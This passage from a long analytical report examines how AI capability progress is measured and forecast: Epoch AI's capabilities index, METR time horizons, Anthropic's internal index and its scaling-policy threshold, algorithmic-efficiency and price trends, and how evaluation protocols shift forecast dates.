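| A | 50% | Not tested | 0 |
| B | 73% | 12% | 1 |
| C | 88% | 50% | 2 |
| D | Not tested | 88% | 3 |

If we set benchmark 1's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1, the capabilities of A, B and C equal their log-odds on it, which are 0, 1 and 2. On benchmark 2, B and C are two log-odds apart but differ by only one unit of capability, so benchmark 2 must have a slope of 2. D is another two log-odds above C on that benchmark, so its capability is one unit higher. D is therefore three units above A, although the two models were never tested on the same benchmark.

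The choice of 0 and 1 for the first benchmark was arbitrary, because the predicted scores don't change if you add a constant to every capability and difficulty, or if you multiply them all by a positive constant and divide the slopes by it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method, fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense language understanding, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The ratio between two rates of increase is the same in any of these units, but the ratio between two scores is not, so a score of 150 doesn't mean "15% more capable than 130".

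The 2025 paper fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. It left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. It estimated each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope by minimizing squared errors, with a small penalty on extreme values. Like METR's horizons, these estimates did not use release dates.

### Choices that enter the index

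Models that took both an old and a new benchmark strongly influence the index because their scores determine how the two benchmarks are placed on one scale. If a better scaffold had raised C's score on benchmark 2 from 50% to 73%, the gap between B and C on that benchmark would have grown to three log-odds and the estimated slope would have risen from 2 to 3. D's lead over C would then have shrunk from one unit to a third of a unit, even though D's own results had not changed. Real fits have more overlapping scores, which limits this distortion, but the newest benchmarks have the fewest. Few models do well on them at first, so according to the paper, the index will probably overestimate their difficulty.

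The scores also come from different test setups. Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself with a consistent setup and takes the others from outside sources, which generally use different scaffolds for different models. It excludes agents built for a single benchmark. When a model has several scores from different settings, Epoch AI keeps the highest. This favours models tested in more settings, and it would make the trend too steep if those are mostly newer models.

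A single number also can't show where a model is strong or weak. Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, an image benchmark. Adding more coding benchmarks would raise Claude's position. Even splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without adding information.

METR now has its own index, the MCI. Kinniment and colleagues present its model in an appendix to their November 2026 report, separately from their checks on time horizons. An index like the ECI needs only test scores, not human completion times, which is a practical advantage as tasks become too long to time people on. The disadvantage is that its points have no everyday meaning.

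The paper compared the ECI with METR's time horizons. The index accounted for 85% of the variation in log horizons, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. In the fit, the horizon doubles with every 0.19 units of capability on the paper's scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 were 0.84 units apart on that scale and are 20 points apart on the published one, so one doubling corresponds to roughly 4.5 ECI points.

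### Epoch AI's evidence for faster progress

Epoch AI's April comparison of eight curves found that the ECI began rising faster when reasoning models arrived. According to its update with data from September 2026, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with six points a year for non-reasoning models. The reasoning line goes through 13 record-setting models from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5, and the non-reasoning line through ten from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. The reasoning line also starts 4.7 points higher, about nine months of progress at the older pace.

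A gain of 14 points a year would correspond to time horizons doubling about every 117 days, using the conversion above. That is between METR's estimated doubling times of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

The ratio of the two lines' slopes depends heavily on GPT-4, because it came out almost a year before the next model on the slower line. Refitting that line to Epoch AI's published scores gives the following results.

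| Older trend | Points per year | Reasoning trend ÷ older trend |
|---|---|---|
| All ten models | 6.4 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4 at the bottom of its 90% interval | 8.8 | 1.6 |
| Without GPT-4 | 10.8 | 1.3 |

Epoch AI has a good reason to include GPT-4, which it considers the first genuine frontier model in the data. But the nine models after it were already improving at 10.8 points a year, most of the way to the pace of reasoning models. This suggests that progress sped up in early 2024, before OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini that September, so reasoning models may have continued a speed-up already under way. The earlier search for a break in the combined index supports this timing, placing the break in April 2024.

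That search also has a high rate of false alarms. On simulated data with no acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. The researchers recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further study.

### Whether equal steps mean equal progress

Calling progress "twice as fast" assumes that one point on the scale represents the same amount of progress at every level. This is true of a thermometer, but nobody has shown that it is true of any measure of AI capability. For example, if a time horizon doubles every 131 days, its logarithm rises at a constant rate, while the number of hours gained each year is 6.9 times the number gained the year before. The same measurements therefore show rapid acceleration when plotted in hours and a steady rate when plotted in doublings.

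For the ECI, the assumed curve determines the size of the steps. On a logistic curve, going from 88% to 98% is as large a gain as going from 50% to 88%. With a normal curve, which has thinner tails and a very similar shape, the second step would be 22% smaller. In general, if real progress is some increasing function g of the index, then

real ratio of rates = measured ratio × g′(newer models) / g′(older models)

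where g′ is the amount of real progress per point. Changing the curve for all benchmarks together would probably leave the broad trend intact, because models near the middle of each benchmark hold the scale in place. It matters more that the ECI assumes the same shape for every benchmark. Tests of chess, science questions and programming may all produce S-shaped curves, but there is no strong reason for those curves to be identical, and the data are too sparse to check. If the shape changed gradually from easier to harder benchmarks, the same scores could fit steady, accelerating or slowing progress.

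The ECI and METR's time horizons may also share an artefact, which would weaken their agreement as evidence of a speed-up in 2024. Many new benchmarks appeared around then, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest. In Epoch AI's data, benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as older ones. An index built from such benchmarks would increasingly measure the skills that developers were improving fastest.

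METR's suite contains a similar change, though its timing fits poorly with the measured acceleration. The shortest tasks are single actions, while most of the others are chains of actions. If a model's chance of getting each action right rises from 97% to 99%, its success rate on single actions rises by two points, but on a chain of 50 it rises from 22% to 61%. Steady improvement would seem to speed up once models had mastered the single actions. But those actions take people at most 30 seconds, and GPT-4 already had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, about a year before the acceleration.

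Some tests could narrow the disagreement. Researchers could refit the ECI with several different curves, score each model only on benchmarks older than the model, or let a benchmark's slope depend on whether it came before or after the model. They could also rate how much reasoning each benchmark requires and check whether the speed-up disappears after adjusting for it. If the speed-up vanished under a slightly different curve, that would be strong evidence against it. Even if it survived, equal intervals on the index might not represent equal gains in capability, since all the versions could distort capability in the same way.

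If the index has shifted towards reasoning, that isn't necessarily an error, because harder work may depend more on reasoning and benchmarks that follow this shift could better measure what people want from AI. The shift would still change what "twice as fast" means. WeirdML V2 is the only measure on which Epoch AI found no acceleration. That result doesn't settle whether the speed-up is real, because it would also fit a real speed-up limited to the skills that developers had trained most.

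### METR's estimate and Anthropic's threshold

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 employees.

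The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the ECI (the AECI). The web page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes it as covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic joins these to Epoch AI's public data, but few scores connect the two sets, so an AECI score isn't directly comparable with a public ECI score. Having so few connecting scores also raises the risk of the kind of joining error shown with models B, C and D.

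| Estimate | Recent pace ÷ earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main AECI estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative analyses of the AECI | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Earlier estimate, without the latest unreleased models | About 1.7 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports the same range across analyses and the same drop to 1.4 with other developers' models. METR offered two explanations for the drop. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look too fast and favour the lower ratio. Or other developers may have tuned their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make their scores misleading and favour the higher ratio.

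A small error around October 2025, where the two periods meet, would change the ratio between their trends. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) puts the recent AECI trend at 29 points a year, so a ratio of 1.9 implies about 15 points a year before that. If the start and end of the two lines stayed fixed, lowering the meeting point by 0.7 points would raise the ratio to 2.0, and raising the meeting point by four points would cut the ratio to 1.4. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, is 4.7 points wide, running from 148.0 to 152.7 on the public scale.

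The start of the comparison period matters even more. On the public ECI, the frontier rose by 14.8 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to GPT-5 Pro in October 2025. Starting a year earlier, with GPT-4, lowers that pace to 9.4. If the AECI behaved similarly, adding that year to METR's baseline would raise the ratio from 1.9 to about 3.0. METR's baseline leaves out the slow progress of 2023, so it is a stricter test of whether progress has accelerated again.

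dprkay redrew METR's graph without the Sonnet models and got quite a good fit with a jump at the first Mythos model, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. The overall gain is much the same as in METR's fit, but part of it comes from a one-off jump. A forecast for the next year should therefore use the slope after the jump, while an estimate of last year's progress should include the jump.

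Including unreleased models makes the recent trend steeper, but two of them may add little independent information. METR (2026) identified one, labelled "Model 3 Early", as a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 that it had tested before release. dprkay noticed that both models had the same dates as public models and scores only 1.6 to 1.7 points apart from theirs, and inferred that each pair was two versions of the same trained model. At 29 points a year, that gap is about three weeks of progress.

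#### Which side of two

Anthropic has to compare its pace with the threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the August comparison. In the public version of its risk report, Anthropic stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but said that exceeding two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

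The estimate is so close to 2.0 that it matters whether the scale's intervals are equal. A value of 1.97 becomes 2.0 if a point near the newest models represents only 1.5% more real progress than a point near the older ones. The AECI's 1.9 becomes 2.0 if the difference is about 5%. No one can establish the spacing of a capability scale precisely enough to rule out either difference.

The result also depends on whether the threshold refers to all acceleration or only the part that AI causes. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and Lorica notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up. If AI causes 80% of the excess in a 1.9-fold pace, AI alone would raise the pace to 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7 times the baseline. The total pace would have to reach 2.25 times the baseline for AI alone to double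 it.

People who read the same evidence have tended to think the threshold has been crossed. Mowshowitz quotes Cotra of METR as concluding, from the assessment and Anthropic's policy, that it "has already been crossed". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was more cautious. It found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had passed the company's early-warning threshold, and agreed that the catastrophic risks from them were low. An early warning is most useful before the danger arrives, which is a reason to act on an estimate near two rather than wait for one clearly above it.

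Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed it. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers. METR's staff had seen measurements of pretraining, reinforcement learning and computing use, as well as internal models' scores, but the published case rests mainly on the AECI and related estimates. According to Mowshowitz, the redactions also cover the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Outsiders can redraw the AECI graph, as dprkay did, but they can't tell whether the redacted evidence would put the ratio above or below two.

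## Algorithmic progress and price trends measured at a fixed score

The trends so far show how test results rise over time. Other trends measure how fast the compute or money needed to reach a fixed score falls. Published rates for language models mostly lie between 1.7-fold and 900-fold a year, and the choice of score explains a good part of that range.

Let R(t) be the least compute or money with which any model in the data had reached the score by date t. With dates in years, the yearly factor is

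F = (R(t₁)/R(t₂))^(1/(t₂ − t₁))

and the halving time is 12/log2 F months. For example, GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, and cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By December 2024 Phi 4 had beaten that score at $0.12. The price fell 312-fold in 1.75 years, so F is about 27. Epoch AI, which collected these prices, reports a factor of 40 because it fits a line through all six record-low prices instead of joining the first to the last.

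The required score affects F because extra compute can make up for worse methods at some scores but not at others. Suppose a model's capability is

C = k log10 R + b(t)

where k is the gain from ten times as much compute and b(t) is the quality of the methods available at date t. If b rises by b′ points a year, the compute needed for a fixed C falls by a factor of F = 10^(b′/k). With b′ = 5 and k = 5, that is tenfold a year. If ten times the compute adds only 2.5 points, it is 100-fold, although the methods improved just as fast. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used an equation of this kind and found a factor of about six, but had only 12 Llama models from which to estimate k.

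Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* describes the same problem in an early study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012, had fallen 44-fold. The saving from newer methods looks small at an easy score, which older methods can reach with somewhat more compute, and huge at a hard score, for which older methods might need an enormous amount.

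The set of models also affects the measured trend, since R falls only when a cheaper model enters the data. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that developers' own technology changed the compute needed for a given capability by up to 61-fold, while methods shared across the industry improved 7.5-fold over the whole period studied. If a less efficient developer reaches a score first and a more efficient one follows, F will be large even if nobody's methods have improved.

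### Language-model loss, 2012 to 2023

The estimate that forecasters have cited most often, a factor of about three a year, comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They held fixed a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text, on three standard collections. Their data covered 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted

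L = A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the amount of training data, each multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the publication date. Training compute is roughly 6ND, so the two growth rates add up to the growth in "effective compute". The compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3. That is a factor of 2.7 a year, or anywhere from 1.8 to 6.3.

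The result also depends on the evaluation protocol. The models' developers split and prepared the test text in different ways, and Ho and colleagues acknowledged that researchers may have adopted more favourable ways over time, though they thought the gains were too large for this to explain. A more serious weakness is the assumption that every developer had equally good methods at any given date. Ho later wrote in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that dropping this assumption might cut the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

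### Gains that depend on training scale

The formula also gives a new method the same proportional advantage at every training scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small models of different designs. An LSTM, the older design, needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer, the design behind today's language models, to reach a fairly easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Most of the other improvements they tested were small and helped about equally at every scale.

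If a method's advantage grows with training compute, measured algorithmic progress can continue without any new ideas. Suppose the advantage is proportional to compute raised to a power γ. Training compute for notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year, so the measured efficiency gain grows by a factor of 4.1^γ a year. For a series of Transformers that use only part of the model for each token, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues calculated growth of 63% a year relative to LSTMs, which implies a γ of about 0.35. Relative to an ordinary Transformer, the same series has a constant twofold advantage, so changing the reference model reduces the measured growth rate to zero.

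Extrapolating to the training scale of 2023, they found a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year. But their largest model had 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude in compute. A small error in the estimate of how LSTMs scale would change the total considerably.

Forecasters often multiply growth in hardware, spending and algorithms into a single rate. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gets about tenfold a year this way. If much of the algorithmic gain comes from larger training runs, a slowdown in spending would also slow measured algorithmic progress, and the combined rate would fall by more than the spending term alone suggests. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises another possibility, that researchers found methods suited to large scales because they were scaling up, and might have looked for different improvements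 if compute had been held constant.

### Catching up to an existing score

Estimates are much higher for the yearly reduction in training compute needed to match a score that some model has already reached. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with the Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks published by the firm Artificial Analysis. The main analysis used about 80 models released from March 2023 to September 2025. At each of 13 score levels, Scher fitted a line to the models that had reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. One level had only one such model and so gave no slope. The weighted average of the other 12 slopes is a 57-fold reduction in compute a year, and their median is 16-fold.

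The weighted estimate (57-fold a year) is higher than the median (16-fold) mostly because of one score level. At 45 points, the fitted price falls 30,000-fold a year, based on six models released within seven months. Excluding that level lowers the weighted estimate to 25-fold. Also excluding the 25-point level, where the fitted price falls 210-fold a year, lowers it to 17-fold. The median is therefore the better summary.

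The 45-point line begins with xAI's Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched its score about a week later with far less, and methods can't have improved that much in a week. A critic on LessWrong argued that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which also used a lot of compute, accounted for most of the result. When Scher removed both models, the weighted estimate fell only to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic then withdrew the claim.

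Another commenter objected to the early scores. Artificial Analysis labels some scores, especially those of older models, as its own estimates until it can test the models properly, and nobody outside the firm knows how it made them. If the estimates are too low, some cheap older models are missing from score levels they had reached, and the price trends at those levels look too steep. Scher kept these scores but repeated the analysis from July 2024 onward, when most scores came from actual tests. The median was 17-fold and the weighted estimate was 71-fold, so the estimated scores probably don't explain the fast rate.

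A larger problem is that the estimate counts training compute but not the compute a model uses to answer. Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model performed better with about a tenth of the training compute, which is a reduction of roughly 40-fold a year. But it cost more to run because it wrote many more tokens per answer, so part of the apparent saving had moved from training to use.

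Catch-up also includes gains from training small models on the outputs of larger ones, which helps followers more than leaders. A 16-fold rate therefore doesn't contradict the factor of three from language-model loss, and neither number measures how fast the frontier would advance if compute stopped growing. People's overall judgments differ less than their headline figures. Scher expected catch-up of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200, and the LessWrong critic's forecast for one score level implied about 13-fold. Ho's best guess for overall software progress is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

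### The price of a fixed score

Developers publish their prices but rarely their training compute, so price trends can be measured from better data than algorithmic progress. Epoch AI took the cheapest model at or above a given score on each of six benchmarks and fitted a line to the record-low prices. Prices per token fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. Using only data from 2024 onward raised the median to 200-fold.

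The score level greatly affects the measured rate, even within one benchmark. The table gives the rates implied by Epoch AI's fitted lines for GPQA Diamond.

| Score to match | First model to reach it | Record-low prices | Period | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | GPT-4 | 6 | March 2023 to December 2024 | 40-fold |
| 50% | GPT-4 Turbo | 6 | November 2023 to December 2024 | 47-fold |
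| 53% | GPT-4o | 4 | May to December 2024 | 870-fold |
| 56% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | June 2024 to February 2025 | 250-fold |

Raising the score threshold from 50% to 53% makes the yearly factor by which prices fall about 18 times as large, even though Epoch AI's own scores on this benchmark have a standard error of around three points. Phi 4, the cheapest model on the 53% trend line, scored exactly 53%. If it had scored 52%, the line would have run through DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash instead, and prices would have fallen about 150-fold per year.

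Price per token can mislead when models differ in how many tokens they use. Epoch AI excluded reasoning models for this reason and found that the cost of running a whole benchmark had fallen at rates broadly similar to those for price per token. The largest difference was 200-fold against 400-fold. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) included reasoning models and multiplied each model's price by the number of tokens it used. By this measure, the cost of a given score fell only five- to tenfold a year from April 2024 to November 2025. On GPQA Diamond, the rate ranged from 1.7-fold for the lowest scores to 31-fold for the highest.

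Counting tokens can't fully explain the lower figures. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* also measured cost per task, on two coding benchmarks, and its halving time implies that costs fall about 64-fold a year. The benchmarks, dates and models all differ between these studies, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

To isolate the effect of algorithmic progress, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, where competition between hosts leaves less room for profit margins to shrink. After dividing out the fall in hardware prices, they estimated that algorithmic efficiency improved about threefold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticises this estimate for its short period, its two benchmarks and its small number of open models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) points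 out that the estimate implies a halving time of seven and a half months, which nearly matches the eight months estimated from language-model loss. But the match only weakly supports either figure, because both have wide ranges and the first concerns the cost of running models since 2024, while the second concerns the compute used to train them up to 2023.

The same data can also show how much of the progress in scores came from bigger budgets. When Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues held the cost of running the benchmark constant, performance on GPQA Diamond improved about half as fast. Holding cost constant made much less difference for competition mathematics and SWE-bench Verified. Meanwhile, the cost of running frontier models on these benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year.

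### Budgets in tokens, dollars and hardware

A tester who wants to keep the budget constant has to choose how to measure it. A fixed number of tokens is easy to enforce, but a larger model uses more computation per token. A dollar limit allows more computation as prices fall, and a fixed share of the available hardware does the same as companies install more and better chips.

The price trends above don't show how many tokens a given budget buys from frontier models. The 50-fold yearly fall in price comes largely from switching to smaller models that match an old score, so someone who always uses the best model doesn't get 50 times as many tokens for the same money a year later.

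For the hardware budget, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives an estimate of how fast the world's capacity to run AI agents is growing. It rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity. If the token budget per task grows by a factor g each year and the horizon's elasticity with respect to budget is ε, a trend measured with a fixed number of tokens misses

ε × log2 g

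doublings a year. With the elasticity of 0.65 from AISI's cyber tasks and g = 4.6, that is 1.4 doublings. AISI's horizons under its 2.5-million-token cap doubled about every 79 days, or 4.6 times a year. Adding 1.4 would shorten the doubling time to about 60 days.

The calculation assumes that all the new capacity goes into longer runs. If people also ran twice as many tasks, the budget for each would grow only 2.3-fold and the addition would be 0.8 doublings. If the number of tasks grew 4.6-fold, the addition would be zero. The calculation also assumes that a token takes no more compute than it did a year earlier, which would be wrong if frontier models got larger.

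Finally, it assumes that the elasticity stays at 0.65 for later models, other kinds of task and larger budgets. Growth of 4.6-fold a year would take two years to cover the twentyfold range that AISI tested. Beyond that range, models might gain more from extra tokens than 0.65 implies, or stop gaining.

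## Carrying protocol uncertainty into a forecast date

A forecaster who expects a time horizon to keep doubling at a steady rate needs three numbers to predict when it will reach a target: the current horizon h, the target H and the doubling time T. The horizon has log2(H/h) doublings to go, so

wait = T × log2(H/h)

The test rules affect both h and T. AISI's two cyber trends, measured at 2.5 million and 50 million tokens per attempt, show how much these rules can change a forecast date. The table uses a target of one working month (167 hours) at 80% success. The horizons are AISI's for the current frontier, and the doubling times are the midpoints of the ranges reported in The Decoder.

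| Budget for the horizon | Budget for the doubling time | Horizon | Doubling time | Doublings to go | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5M tokens | 2.5M tokens | 2 hours | 79 days | 6.4 | 504 days |
| 50M tokens | 50M tokens | 14 hours | 45 days | 3.6 | 161 days |
| 50M tokens | 2.5M tokens | 14 hours | 79 days | 3.6 | 283 days |
| 2.5M tokens | 50M tokens | 2 hours | 45 days | 6.4 | 287 days |

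Counting from mid-July 2026, the low-budget trend reaches the target in early December 2027 and the high-budget trend in late December 2026.

No protocol supports the two mixed rows, though they look like a sensible compromise. Pairing 14 hours with 79 days assumes that the gap between horizons under the two budgets, which had been widening, will stay at sevenfold. There may be reasons to expect this, but it is a prediction that the trend will break, so it needs its own argument. Pairing two hours with 45 days assumes that horizons under the tight cap will suddenly start growing as fast as horizons without it.

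A forecaster should therefore draw the level and the slope together, which in a simulation means picking a protocol at random and using both its horizon and its doubling time. Picking the two separately would take half the draws from the mixed rows and cut the standard deviation of the wait from 172 days to 124, even though the forecaster had no new information.

Drawing the current horizon and the doubling time separately makes the range of forecast dates too narrow whenever the evaluation rules that lengthen the horizon also shorten the doubling time. The range is too wide if the rules lengthen the horizon but slow its growth. Splitting a budget into many short runs may slow growth in this way, since it raised scores but helped newer models less than older ones.

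The high-budget date is probably a little too early because it assumes a doubling time of 45 days, which is hard to reconcile with AISI's other figures. A doubling time of about 57 days fits them better and would lengthen the wait from 161 days to 204.

Both forecasts also go far beyond the data. The longest task in AISI's suite takes an expert 12 hours, and the target is 14 times as long. The low-budget forecast covers 2.6 doublings within the suite's range and 3.8 beyond it, while the high-budget forecast starts above 12 hours. If each doubling beyond 12 hours took twice as long as the earlier ones, the wait would be about 800 days in the low-budget forecast and 320 in the high-budget one. AISI describes its exponential curve as an imperfect model and not a prediction.

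### From an event to a range of dates

The first step is to name an event that someone could later check. For example, a forecast could say when a model will solve 80% of self-contained cyber exercises that take an expert 167 hours, with 50 million tokens per attempt. "AI reaches a one-month cyber horizon" is too vague, because whether it has happened depends on the token budget and the success rate. Someone would still have to build the exercises. Breaking into a defended company network is a different event, and AISI warns that its results don't show how well these abilities would work against defended systems.

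The forecaster then chooses the protocol that most resembles the event. An attacker can see whether an exploit has worked, try again and pay for long runs. AISI's runs with up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, so even a poorly funded attacker has no reason to stop at 2.5 million. For a forecast about office work that nobody checks closely, a protocol with a single submission, no feedback and a required success rate well above 50% would be more suitable.

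The next step is to list other protocols that a careful tester could defend. For cyber tasks, one is the protocol in the Lyptus Research study, which uses a budget of two million tokens and a 50% success rate. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* gives a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024 under that protocol. At that rate, going from a 3.1-hour horizon to a one-month horizon would take 33 months, about twice as long as under AISI's low budget, even though 50% success is easier to reach than 80%. Lyptus retested only one model with a larger budget, which is not enough to calculate a doubling time or forecast a date for that budget.

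The forecaster should refit the whole trend under each protocol, because correcting only the newest model's horizon produces the same kind of mismatch as the mixed rows. Ideally, testers would run every model under every protocol. Where they have run only some, a regression can combine the results:

log2 h(m, p) = a + b × t(m) + c(p) + d(p) × t(m) + u(m) + error

Here h(m, p) is the horizon of model m under protocol p, and t(m) is the model's release date in years, counted from the present. A reference protocol has the level a and the slope b. The term c(p) is another protocol's level effect today, and d(p) is its slope effect, the interaction between protocol and release date. The term u(m) allows a model to be better or worse than the trend under every protocol. The wait is then

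(log2 H − a − c(p)) / (b + d(p))

With AISI's low budget as the reference, a is 1 (the base-2 logarithm of two hours) and b is 4.6 doublings a year. For the larger budget, c is 2.8 doublings and d is 3.5 doublings a year. Leaving out d would apply the same correction to every model and produce the unsupported figure of 283 days.

Estimating d requires both old and new models. With only two or three, the estimate will be mostly noise, so a forecaster should use a range of values instead of setting d to zero. The steepest values of d are impossible for AISI's trends because they imply that the larger budget once shortened horizons.

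Forecasters should weight each protocol by how closely it resembles the event being forecast. Two protocols can both be accurate and still give different dates, because they measure different things. An equal-weight average of AISI's two waits is 332 days, which neither trend predicts, so reporting both dates or the full two-peaked distribution is better.

Finally, the forecaster should report where the spread comes from. This table varies one assumption at a time in the cyber example.

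| Assumption | Wait at 2.5M tokens | Wait at 50M tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 504 days | 161 days |
| Doubling time at either end of the reported range | 428 to 581 days | 143 to 179 days |
| Current horizon twice or half as long | 425 to 583 days | 116 to 206 days |
| Each doubling takes 5% less or 5% more time than the last | 441 to 577 days | 151 to 172 days |

The second and third variations represent sampling error, and the last represents uncertainty about the curve. None of them eliminates the difference between the budgets. The total variance is the average variance within each protocol plus the variance between the protocols' average waits. If everything except the protocol gave standard deviations of 100 days at the low budget and 30 days at the high one, the choice of budget would account for about 84% of the total variance.

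### What bootstrap intervals leave out

Published intervals for time horizons usually cover only sampling error. Researchers calculate them with a bootstrap, which draws a new set of results at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, and recalculates the horizon. AISI drew 1,000 resamples of its tasks and runs. Every resample used the same token budget, scaffold, success threshold, human times and type of curve, so the interval doesn't measure how the horizon would change if any of these were different.

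A bootstrap resamples observed results, so it can't include failures that never occurred. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, so it also solves them whenever they appear in a resample. But six tasks are too few to establish an 80% success rate at that length. If a model either always or never solved a given task, one that failed 39% of all such tasks would still have a 5% chance of solving six chosen at random.

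Intervals for individual models also can't be converted directly into an interval for the trend. If a resample happens to contain easy tasks, every model's horizon rises, so errors in the difference between two models are smaller than their separate intervals suggest. METR makes this point about its own error bars. To get an interval for a date, a forecaster should refit every model and the trend line on each resample, then calculate one date from that line. Within a protocol, too, each date then uses a level and slope from the same fit.

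### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

In January 2026 Cotra predicted the longest 50% horizon any model would reach on METR's software tasks by the end of the year. Cotra started from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours. METR's trend since 2019, slightly less than two doublings a year, would bring that to a little under 20 hours. Cotra raised the median to 24 hours because recent growth might have been faster, and put the 80th percentile at about 40 hours.

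That forecast used METR's original task suite and stayed close to its longest trend line. The table extends five of METR's trends from Opus 4.5's release to 31 December 2026, using the model's horizon on the task suite for each trend.

| Task suite | Line starts in | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TH1 | 2019 | 196 days | 20 hours |
| TH1 | 2023 | 165 days | 26 hours |
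| TH1 | 2024 | 109 days | 62 hours |
| TH1.1 | 2023 | 131 days | 45 hours |
| TH1.1 | 2024 | 89 days | 122 hours |

Three of the five results are above Cotra's 80th percentile. One of them, 45 hours, comes from the trend METR proposed when it released TH1.1, 15 days after the forecast. Changing the tasks was enough to move the central projection above most of Cotra's range before any new model had appeared.

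Opus 4.6 came out a week later, and by March Cotra expected a horizon of more than 100 hours by the end of the year. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was only about 12 hours, so no measurement had yet passed the original 24 hours. Cotra relied partly on results on individual tasks. Of 19 software tasks that METR estimated at more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably.

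The new forecast also depends on which tasks count. It covers software work like that in METR's suite, where tasks are not very precisely specified. Cotra thought agents already had horizons of more than 100 hours on extremely well-specified projects, such as writing a compiler. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026 on fairly difficult software tasks that are easy to check. Even one working year, about 2,000 hours, is more than four doublings above 100 hours, but both forecasts can be right because they cover different kinds of tasks.

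Long projects raise a further problem, because people can divide most of them among a team. Cotra reports a colleague's proposal to measure difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. That would reduce the measured length of a month-long task far more than that of a one-hour task, which is hard to share. The newest models' horizons would shrink the most, and the measured trend would become flatter. A forecast of "100 hours" therefore has to specify whether it means one person's working time or a team's calendar time. It also needs a suite that can measure horizons of that length, such as the longer one that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November.

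### The AI Futures Model

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, the AI Futures Project, forecasts when AI will reach certain milestones instead of forecasting horizons. One milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful for programming that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. The model's forecast for full automation of coding was three to five years later than that of the group's earlier model, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

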